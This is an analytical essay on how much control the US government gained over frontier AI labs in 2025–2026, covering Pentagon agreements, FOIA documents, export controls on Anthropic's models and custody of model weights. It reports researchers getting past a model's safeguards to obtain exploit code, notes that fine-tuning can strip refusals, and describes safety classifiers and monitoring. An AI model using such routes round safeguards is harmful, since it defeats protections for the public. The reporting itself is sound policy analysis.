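The department publishes a daily list of its larger awards. An entry typically gives the contractor's legal name, the type of agreement, an identifying number, the value, the money committed and an expected completion date. Most press releases contain only two or three of these. The identifying number is especially useful because readers can search for it in databases of federal awards.

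OpenAI's agreement number leads to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page on a commercial service that republishes federal award data. It confirms that the agreement is a prototype OTA. The entry records significant participation by a "nontraditional" contractor and no funding from outside the government, indicating which of the four legal conditions the department relied on. It also describes the award as competed, a detail missing from OpenAI's announcement. Competition for the initial award is one of the conditions for follow-on production work without another competition.

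But award data contain mistakes and gaps. The same page lists Las Vegas as the place of performance, while the department stated in its notice that most of the work will happen in the Washington area. Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending site: an $18,960 award from the State Department. The $200 million defense agreement was missing, although the Defense Department had announced it. An agreement's absence from one database is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

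Knowing the instrument also helps distinguish between dealings with the same company. HigherGov's *HC105023D0002-W519TC25FA214* records a fixed-price order for Google cloud services, some of them approved for secret data, under a contract that several cloud companies share. The order was worth up to $3,685,628, more than the department initially committed to Google's AI prototype. So Google was selling an existing service under an ordinary order while it built prototypes under a negotiated agreement.

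When a government agency gets a lab's models through another company, the relevant terms may be in a contract that does not name the lab, so a search for contracts in the lab's name can miss the arrangement. An intelligence agency that uses Claude through Palantir has a contract with Palantir, which has its own contract with Anthropic. Agencies can similarly get OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Washington Technology reports that the government had approved Microsoft's OpenAI-based cloud services for the highest classification level months before OpenAI got its own defense award.

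### Separate the ceiling from the commitment

The four agreements had a combined ceiling of $800 million, the figure in the headlines. A ceiling is the most the government may eventually pay. At award, the department obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 on each agreement. The total was just under $8 million, about 1 percent of the ceiling.

Press reports often blur the difference between a contract's ceiling and the money actually obligated. The Washington Times' *OpenAI scores $200 million contract* described the Pentagon as paying OpenAI under a $200 million contract, even though it quoted the company's own reference to a ceiling. Breaking Defense reported the $2 million obligation, but it contrasted OpenAI's project, which was due to finish in July 2026, with other large technology contracts that stretch over many years and guarantee only a small part of their value.

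That contrast has not held up well. By March 31, 2026, OpenAI's award record still showed about $2 million obligated, although the end date had been extended by a year, to June 2027. The recorded maximum had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. HigherGov's data may lag and may omit payments for classified work, so OpenAI could have received more, but counting the $200 million as spent would require further evidence.

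The notice also estimated that Anthropic would complete its work in July 2026, but the company described a two-year agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* supports the company's account, giving an end date of July 14, 2027. That entry still lists the agreement as open, but its data is from August 2025, six months before the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Readers should check when a record was last updated before relying on its status.

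The ceiling sets the level of approval and lets the department add work up to that amount without starting again. Comparing it with the lab's revenue can also show how much the department might matter as a customer. Breaking Defense put OpenAI's full ceiling at 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that the company then claimed. Even that figure may overstate the department's share, because it compares the ceiling for the whole project with one year's revenue.

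### Follow the amendments

An agreement can change much more after it is signed than the original announcement suggests. In June 2025, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all uses had to comply with the company's policies, which prohibited using its technology to develop or use weapons. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment that extended the work to the military's classified networks. To know the limits on that work, a reader needs the 2026 terms, because the 2025 statement described a different policy and a smaller project.

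Those terms changed again within days, when OpenAI and the department added language on domestic surveillance after public criticism. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the new text barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which the company had published to defend the original deal, now includes the addition as an update, so a copy saved on the page's first day would lack it.

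Axios also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies would not use the services. This assurance is weaker evidence than the surveillance clause, which binds both parties if it is in the executed agreement. Altman's post gives only OpenAI's understanding. The department could honor that understanding for years, but a reader cannot tell from the post whether OpenAI could enforce it.

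New work can also arrive through separate announcements. OpenAI promised a custom version of ChatGPT for a Pentagon AI platform in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By May 2026 the department had agreed with eight companies to use AI on classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, and supposes that the other seven accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI. That is reasonable, since the announcement used the same phrase, "lawful operational use", for all eight, but it is still a guess, so a reader should not copy OpenAI's published terms into an assessment of Google.

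Agreements can also shrink. Harris and Cho recount that GSA took Anthropic off its main government-wide purchasing schedule after the president's order in February 2026 and put it back after a judge temporarily blocked the order in March. Whether agencies could easily buy Claude that spring depended on the week, though the August 2025 press release remained online.

### What The Intercept obtained

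The best evidence on the four defense agreements came from a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lawsuit. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with frontier labs and obtained more than 400 pages, which it reported on in September 2026. The pages are contract papers for the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and later amendments.

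They show that the labs agreed to provide much more than software. Besides prototypes meant to improve military advantage or decision making, the labs promised training seminars, tabletop exercises (simulations in which participants talk through a crisis) and forecasts of the risks that future models might bring. Google also agreed to brief officials on adversaries' use of AI. All four agreements include a clause on two-way information sharing, and OpenAI's February amendment provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher interviewed by The Intercept, thinks the documents show much closer integration than people had understood.

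She is right that the press releases gave little idea of this. But most of these duties require a lab to teach or advise officials, which does not give it the right to make decisions. The Intercept's description of the relationship as "surprisingly intimate" should carry less weight than the clauses it quotes. The outlet discloses that it has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. The lawsuit is another reason to separate the text of the documents from the commentary, though it doesn't cast doubt on the documents themselves, which the government released.

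The government blacked out many of the passages that would help most with grading. Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but their descriptions are redacted. Officials cited both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so a redaction may cover a lab's trade secrets rather than classified material. In OpenAI's February 27 amendment, the government redacted the entire section headed "System Oversight". That section could let OpenAI monitor how the military uses its model or let the department supervise OpenAI, and the two would have opposite effects on a grade.

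Other papers were missing. The set included OpenAI's agreement for classified networks, but The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalents from other contractors. Anthropic had refused to sign such an amendment. The Intercept notes that none of the papers released for Google and xAI has a section on oversight. That would mean more if the papers included their classified-network agreements, which might have contained a similar section or a stronger one. A request for the Pentagon's contracts with the labs also might not turn up a private contract, such as the one between Anthropic and Palantir.

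### Ask whether both sides executed the document

The Intercept reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that one document in the release, a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper on February 6, 2026, that recorded OpenAI's agreement to a version with that number. OpenAI replied that the text was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the department had removed the phrase before anyone signed.

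Several facts support The Intercept's first reading. It had asked the Pentagon only for final, executed documents, excluding drafts. None of the pages it received is marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit also confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed contract.

Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no firm date. A Pentagon official suggested that someone had released a draft by mistake, but he could not explain how, and he stopped answering questions. The signature page shows that the parties agreed to a text numbered P00003, but not which one, because two different texts could have carried that number during negotiations.

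The two denials differ in scope. The Pentagon's spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if the parties had signed a contract containing it on February 6 and replaced that contract three weeks later. OpenAI's denial is broader, because the company says it never agreed to such language. Neither has published the final text. The February 27 amendment doesn't settle the question, because the government blacked out everything under the heading where the phrase had appeared.

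Until the government produces the correct version, the document is good evidence of what the department wanted from OpenAI, but it does little to show that OpenAI agreed to supply it.

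## Who steers research, model behavior and release

If OpenAI had accepted the wording about refusals, the Department of Defense would have gained a say over how one version of a model behaves, but not over OpenAI's next training run or the release of ChatGPT to the public. A government can have a lot of power over one of these matters and none over the others, so the first of the seven tests works better as four questions: who chooses what the lab trains, who tunes the model's behavior, who may see a model before release, and who can stop the release.

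| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The government has no say | It specifies and pays for a prototype or special version | Its priorities take a regular share of the lab's own researchers or computing power | It orders or must approve the lab's general training runs |
| Behavior | The government uses the same model as everyone else | It sets requirements for the version it buys | It helps shape models that the lab sells to others, but the lab has the last word | The lab needs its agreement to set the behavior of general models |
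| Early access | Officials see a model when the public does | They test a model they are buying before they accept it | They test general models before release, under an arrangement the lab can leave | The lab must let them in first, or needs their agreement to show the model to others |
| Release | The government has no say | It can reject its own delivery and must license weapons exports | It can get a lab to delay or narrow a general release by asking | It can block or withdraw a general model |

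If the whole test needs a single grade, the highest of the four is better than an average, which could hide a veto. Grades 2 and 3 differ in what happens when the lab and the government disagree. If the lab can go ahead despite the government's objection, the government has influence but no decision right.

### Briefings, advice and "iterative refinement"

In the contract papers that The Intercept obtained, all four labs agree to give the department access to their best language models and comment on its plans for adopting AI. They also agree to brief officials on how their models perform, likely future uses and where the technology is heading. In return, the department may give the labs test data built around military tasks, its own AI plans, and briefings on missions and threats. One stated purpose of those briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies". Of the quoted clauses,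 this one comes closest to addressing the labs' own decisions about research and release.

The risk forecasts are meant to help the department avoid "strategic surprise". An official who hears about a model months early can plan a budget around it or argue against it, but nothing in the quoted text lets the official stop it.

A lab that skipped its briefings would breach the agreement, but as far as the published clauses show, a lab that gave them could then train something the department disliked without breaching it. The department is just as free to ignore the labs' advice about its strategy. Older defense firms have a comparable duty. Procurement rules have long required major contractors to report their self-directed research projects if they want to recover the cost through their contracts, but the firms still choose the projects.

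"Iterative refinement" is harder to score because the published wording doesn't make clear which models would be refined. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would allow repeated improvement of "frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If that means special versions for the department, it is ordinary prototype work and scores 1. If it means the general models, military feedback would go into products that the labs sell to everyone, which would score 2 on behavior, though the department wouldn't have the final say in either case.

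Sophia Goodfriend, the Cambridge researcher, draws a stronger conclusion from the same papers. She is struck that engineers work "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing, and she doubts that the labs' contractual limits restrain the department much. Formal powers such as a veto may matter little when officials and engineers work together every day and want the same result. But it becomes clear who has the right to decide when they disagree, and in the largest disagreement so far Anthropic refused the department's terms for classified networks.

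Goodfriend also points out that labs with "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons had signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems". That term covers much more than weapons, including software that defends a network without waiting for an operator, so the clause alone doesn't show that the labs broke a promise.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, worries about power moving the other way. She told The Intercept that the labs' risk forecasts have rested on little evidence and stressed the risks that suit the labs, such as an arms race. In her view, a company that reports on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest, and independent assessment would serve the public better.

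Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies now both estimate risk and decide how much of it the public should bear. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should only estimate the risk. He wanted society's decision-makers, who have to weigh public values as well as probabilities, to decide how much risk was acceptable.

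If they are right, the labs are gaining control of decisions that belong to the state, which is the reverse of a government takeover. The clauses themselves don't give labs that control, because officials can still reject a forecast. But an agency without its own testers will find it hard to reject one, so Khlaaf's objection is strongest where the government cannot check what a lab tells it.

### Who tunes the military's models

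A model built for the public will refuse some ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A defense customer will therefore want different behavior, and asking for it is a way of specifying the product.

The disputed text of OpenAI's amendment P00003 contained such a request. The deliverables included "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for unnamed national security problems. The Intercept quotes the text as defining these models as "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates". Khlaaf thinks the latter phrase likely means few or no safeguards, but it could also mean that the models stop refusing routine military questions and keep their other limits. The passage doesn't set a target refusal rate or list the requests the models should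 accept.

Whether OpenAI signed this text still seems unresolved. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* revisited the dispute later in September 2026 and reported the same denials, with no full contract from OpenAI.

Whether OpenAI signed the phrase matters less for this test than the headlines suggest. If it did, the department set a requirement for a version it was buying, which is grade 1 on behavior, however troubling the requirement. If OpenAI struck the phrase out and still got the contract, as it claims, then the lab was able to refuse the department's request. The February 27 amendment keeps the heading about refining "Mission Models", so OpenAI probably did agree to adapt models for national security work, whatever their refusal rates.

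The limits on those models may still change. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* reports that in March 2026 Sam Altman acknowledged OpenAI did not yet fully understand which safeguards a secure deployment needs. He expected to work them out with the department step by step. Such joint work is normal in prototyping. It would count as grade 3 only if the department could impose its preference on models OpenAI sells elsewhere.

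Anthropic adapted its own models for classified work and kept its safeguards on them. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Claude Gov handled classified material better than the public model but still refused some requests. It also reports that separate classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen a conversation) could block a request or flag it for later review, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. This account relies partly on private sources, and thezvi did not know whether the contract guaranteed the monitoring or the department merely tolerated it. Anthropic would have had a decision right only if the contract guaranteed the monitoring, since otherwise the department could have ended it.

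By September 2026 the department was using "military-tuned" versions of other labs' models, including on its GenAI.mil platform. Vincent (2026) uses the phrase in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* but does not explain who did the tuning or what it changed. Some of what users notice may come from the platform instead of the model. One official complained to Vincent that he could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to his inbox, and that he got far more done at home with a paid Claude account. The models score 1 on behavior, but the score is uncertain until someone publishes who adjusts them.

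Purchasing rules can also shape model behavior across many vendors. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), citing DefenseScoop, reports that the Pentagon issued contract templates in October 2026 to enforce this. Under the White House guidance behind the templates, an agency may end a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a noncompliant model. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too.

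The government's terms for a model are formally a customer's specification, but a lab that sells one model to everybody may find it cheaper to change that model than to maintain a federal version. The terms would then reach customers who never agreed to them. A lab could avoid this by adding instructions or filters for federal users only. Readers can check whether the lab did this or changed the shared model.

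Government specialists have already influenced a model that anyone can use. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025 was running on ordinary Claude traffic. The company reported about 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests.

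This goes beyond what a defense customer normally gets, since it affects people who have nothing to do with the government, and it scores 2 on behavior. Much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is secret, so Anthropic could not have distinguished dangerous questions from harmless ones well on its own. The company still decided whether to install the classifier.

### Who sees a model first

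NIST's August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The institute could run its own evaluations and suggest improvements, but it could not block a model's release. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Cairo Review reports that the department later published a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined the voluntary testing, but soon took it down. Officials evidently had not settled how to present the arrangement.

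The executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made early access more formal and brought in the intelligence agencies. It requires several departments to develop classified tests of AI models' capabilities in cyber operations, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments must also design a voluntary framework for early access of up to 30 days before a developer first releases a model to "other trusted partners". Officials may help choose these partners, who may receive the model well before the public does.

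An earlier draft of the order had allowed an access period of up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies would have had little reason to argue over the length of a voluntary scheme they expected to ignore. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the access period, and says the framework could become a basis for more substantial oversight.

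In November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described the testing as voluntary and run by the NSA. By then, OpenAI had come to support federal testing, possibly through CAISI. The choice of agency matters because the NSA reportedly uses Mythos itself, and an agency that wants to use a powerful model has reasons beyond checking its safety to see it early. The order calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and limits on use, but the labs have to rely on the agency to respect them.

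The framework scores 2 on early access because a lab may decline to take part. But the order's rejection of licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Another section leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards, using prompts that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The researchers' report prompted the government to act.

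On June 12, a Commerce Department letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the letter came with a threat of prosecution. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

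Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. In later tests, Anthropic found that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Those are a company's tests of its own product, and the government may have known something it did not share. But the government gave the decision little internal scrutiny. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

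The letter's legal basis was thin. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation that lets Commerce tell a particular company it needs a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two problems. First, the cited regulation concerns military-intelligence use by parties from a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Second, for a foreigner inside the United States, the rules count access as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code, and people who use Fable 5 get answers to their questions without seeing the weights.

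Commerce could reply that access does give away the technology, because foreign labs can collect a model's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. The Harvard essay expresses doubt that this reply would succeed. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with effort, yet the regulations do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Members of Congress also asked questions, and the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) from Rep. Liccardo's office described the action as apparently a significant new use of export-control powers. On June 23, a legal technology company sued.

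None of this restored the models. In a June 26 letter, Commerce first allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of named organizations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models but did not elaborate. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

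The government scored 3 on release while the controls lasted. It withdrew a commercial model worldwide, and Anthropic complied despite thinking the decision was wrong.

The controls also gave officials leverage over the model's behavior. During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic says the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The company had described the original finding as minor, so it probably would not have accepted the extra false alarms so quickly if its best model had still been on sale. Anthropic presents the work as cooperation, and no published order required the change, so grade 2 on behavior fits better than 3.

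Anthropic made wider promises when the models returned. It will give designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before broad release. It will also set up teams to work on "shared government priorities" and reserve significant computing power for government testing and research. These promises move the training question to grade 2, but only just, because the work concerns security and evaluation and gives officials no say over what Anthropic trains next. Anthropic made the commitments in a company announcement and could presumably revise them.

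### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure over its next model. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Mayer Brown quotes a developer, apparently OpenAI, describing its approach as the strongest path to wider availability "in the coming weeks". The developer was also working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". General customers had to wait, and OpenAI treated the delay as a step toward rules it could plan around.

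The government gets grade 2 when a lab narrows a release because officials ask. The grade would be 3 if OpenAI expected to receive a letter like Anthropic's if it refused. OpenAI probably had Anthropic's example in mind, since the controls on Fable 5 lasted until the end of June. But no threat to OpenAI is publicly known, and OpenAI may have shared the officials' concern about a model with strong cyber capabilities. Its grade on release should therefore be marked uncertain.

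### Purchasing or regulation

The strongest power the government used over a lab's release decisions in 2026 came from export-control law, not from the Pentagon's contracts. In June, the Commerce Department used that law to take an Anthropic model off the market. Anthropic then had the worst standing of any frontier lab as a defense supplier. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, and in March the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Export-control law applies to American labs whether or not they sell to the Pentagon, so reading all four 2025 Pentagon agreements without redactions would not have revealed this power.

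Purchasing has mattered more for model behavior, because the department can set requirements for the versions it buys. Early access grew out of voluntary agreements, but a lab that has seen Commerce withdraw a competitor's product feels less free to decline them.

The legal case for the controls was weak, but that may not protect the next lab much. Anthropic shut down its models within hours, while a court challenge can take months, and the controls were gone a week after the first lawsuit. The government could use the same method again and get most of what it wants before a judge rules.

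Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Such a law would make the veto permanent, so every frontier lab would score 3 on release. But the law would not by itself amount to fusion, because it would also replace a confidential letter to one company with criteria that apply to every lab, as in drug approval.

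## Who holds the model weights

In June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 without having a copy of the model. By contrast, a government that holds the weights can keep using a model after the developer wants it to stop. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), and a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

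An agency's license may forbid some of this, but the developer can enforce the license only if it learns of a breach, and it may not be able to monitor a machine on a classified network. Judging custody therefore requires considering both what the agreement allows and what each side could do in practice.

### From the developer's servers to sole government custody

At one end of the range, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and a customer who loses access has no copy to run.

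A government region is a set of data centers that a cloud company reserves for public agencies and runs under federal security rules. In June 2025 the GSA and the Department of Defense authorized Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work on such systems, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department.

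An air-gapped classified cloud has no connection to outside networks. Someone has to bring each new version of a model across the gap with the government's permission, so the developer can't quietly replace the model. If the weights are on a government machine instead, the agency or its laboratory contractor controls the hardware, with no cloud company in between.

Under escrow, a neutral third party keeps a copy of the weights and gives it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code. It would suit a frontier model less well, because the copy goes out of date with each new version and the customer also needs the software and engineers to run it. Much would depend on how the contract defines the event, because a government that could trigger release by declaring an emergency could get the weights whenever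 it chose.

In a simple version of two-party custody, the parties encrypt the weights with a key, K, and split the key into two random-looking strings of bits, A and B, so that K = A ⊕ B. This means each bit of K is 1 where the matching bits of A and B differ, and 0 where they agree. The lab keeps A and the government keeps B, and neither string alone gives any information about K. A tamper-resistant processor combines the two, decrypts the weights internally and runs the model. Neither side can start the model alone, but either can stop it by withholding its string the next time the processor needs it. The scheme depends on the processor resisting tampering, and whoever holds the machine has time to look for a way to defeat its protections.

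No frontier lab and government are publicly known to have used escrow or two-party custody. Sole government custody does exist, but for a model that no frontier lab made. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype that Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia trained together. Each laboratory trained the model on its own data, then sent the others only the updated weights. Software averaged the three sets of weights into one model and returned it for the next round. A memorandum covered the exchange of weights. The laboratories wanted their own model partly because commercial ones often gave poor answers to questions about nuclear weapons work.

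The table below covers the copy of the weights that the government uses or would receive. It shows what each arrangement normally makes possible, although a license may forbid some of it. In every row but the last, the developer normally keeps a master copy.

| Arrangement | Run | Inspect | Copy | Fine-tune | Update | Monitor | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
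| Government region of a commercial cloud | Cloud company | Developer; perhaps cloud company | Developer and cloud company | Developer | Developer, through cloud company | Depends on contract | Developer, through cloud company |
| Air-gapped classified cloud | Cloud company, for the government | Cleared staff whom the government admits | Cloud company, if the government agrees | Cloud company or developer, if the government agrees | Developer, if government and cloud company agree | Government | Government and cloud company |
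| Government machine | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government, using a new version from the developer | Government | Government |
| Escrow | Government, after release | Government, after release | Government, after release | Government, after release | Developer, by new deposits | Government, after release | Government, after release |
| Two-party custody | Both together | Neither, if the hardware holds | Both together | Both together | Both together | As agreed | Either alone |
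| Sole government custody | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government |

The grade depends on which copy of the weights the government controls. Control of a delivered copy is normal, but control of the lab's master copy would extend to the product the lab sells to everyone else.

- **Grade 0:** the government has no copy of its own, or only one that anybody can download.
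- **Grade 1:** the government, or a cloud company acting for it, holds a delivered copy and controls when it changes. The developer keeps the master copy.
- **Grade 2:** the government may alter the lab's general model, pass it on or keep it indefinitely without the lab's consent, or it sets security terms for the master copy under an arrangement the lab can leave.
- **Grade 3:** the government holds the only master copy, or the lab needs its agreement to run, copy or move the master.

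Two-party custody can therefore score 1 or 3. It scores 1 if it covers only the government's copy, because the lab then keeps more control than it would after a normal delivery. It scores 3 if it covers the master copy, because the lab then can't run its own business without the government's half of the key.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The most detailed public account of a frontier model on a government machine concerns Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer that runs an OpenAI model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced the partnership in January 2025 and described a plan to work with Microsoft to install o1 or another OpenAI reasoning model on Venado for scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI promised to review use cases in nuclear security carefully and to have researchers with security clearances advise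 on safety.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which draws on a January 2026 visit to the laboratory, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases contained the weights of o3, a newer model than the one OpenAI had named in its plan. The laboratory's computers have no link to the wider internet. Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT.

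Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. Vox dates the move to August 2025, after a period of more general research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said in a statement dated August 28 that the move had happened "earlier this year" and that the machine was now running o3. The two dates could refer to the same event, or the laboratory could have changed networks some time before it used the model on secret problems. The timing matters for custody because OpenAI's uncleared engineers would have had easier access to the machine while it was outside the classified network. By the end of August, the weights were on a network that OpenAI could not enter without the government's permission.

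The move also hurt the laboratory by cutting off unclassified projects that had been using Venado. This is one reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision.

Triad National Security, the contractor that runs Los Alamos for the NNSA, has day-to-day control of the machine and can presumably delete the model. OpenAI can't delete it remotely, though its agreement may let it demand deletion when the license ends. Neither published account makes clear who may modify the weights. OpenAI might have delivered them encrypted and kept a key, which would leave the laboratory with much less control than the delivery in briefcases suggests.

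The most important unknown is whether the laboratory has fine-tuned o3 on its own secrets. Vox describes the results of past nuclear tests as training data for AI, but doesn't specify which model, and scientists could also give o3 documents to read without changing its weights. If the laboratory did fine-tune o3 on weapons data, the new weights would almost certainly be classified. OpenAI could not then take them back, regardless of its license terms for the original weights. The public record also doesn't show whether the laboratory may copy o3 to other machines, or whether its version refuses the same requests as the public one.

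On this evidence, the deployment scores 1 on custody, though the grade is uncertain. It would score 2 if the laboratory is allowed to retrain the model or pass it on without OpenAI's consent. Nothing suggests a 3, because OpenAI retained its master copy and kept selling o3 to the public.

OpenAI also has some leverage even though the laboratory holds the weights. It has released stronger models since May 2025, and the laboratory can get one only if OpenAI agrees to deliver it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised at how quickly people came to depend on the first model.

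### Why holding Llama proves little

An agency can download Meta's Llama, install it on an air-gapped machine, fine-tune it on secret data and keep it permanently. Meta can't monitor that copy or withdraw it. This would look like an extreme case of government custody if the table were the only test.

Downloading model weights that Meta gives away scores 0, because a university or a foreign army can do the same. The download gives the government no power over Meta, which can still train, change and publish its models as it pleases.

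An agency that fine-tunes Llama on its own data becomes the sole holder of the resulting version, but Meta loses nothing, so the grade stays at 0. Possession counts toward fusion when the government can also exclude others from the model, especially the company that made it. A ban on publishing the next version would be a much stronger sign of state control than many government copies of the current one, though it would count under the release test.

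### What the courts heard about a model after delivery

In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a statute about adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government argued that Anthropic could disable Claude after delivering it, or change how it behaved, before or during military operations.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, denied in a court declaration that the company could sabotage its AI tools during war. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff can't log in to a military system to alter or disable a model. Anthropic could supply an update only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services. The company also couldn't see what military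 users typed.

Anthropic repeated the point in April in a 96-page filing with the federal appeals court in Washington (Associated Press report in Newsday, 2026). It also said in the filing that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic, accused of being a potential saboteur, had a motive to describe itself as powerless, so the government's response matters more than the company's denials. By August the government had largely given up the accusation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's whole rationale, and that the government had backed away from its central argument about back-door access, which the court wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard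 to inspect.

"Undisputedly" here means that the parties did not genuinely dispute the facts that mattered, so the court gave summary judgment, which is a decision without a trial. The court did not send an expert to examine the classified system. But the government had access to that system and a strong interest in finding a back door, so its failure to defend the claim is good evidence against it.

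The ruling also describes a safeguard in Claude Gov that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot intervene or change the model's behavior. Anthropic's limits on military use are "purely contractual" because it has no technical means of enforcing them. This contradicts thezvi's account, in which Anthropic's engineers monitored use and classifiers could block requests. The court's finding is the better evidence, although the safeguards may have differed between versions or platforms.

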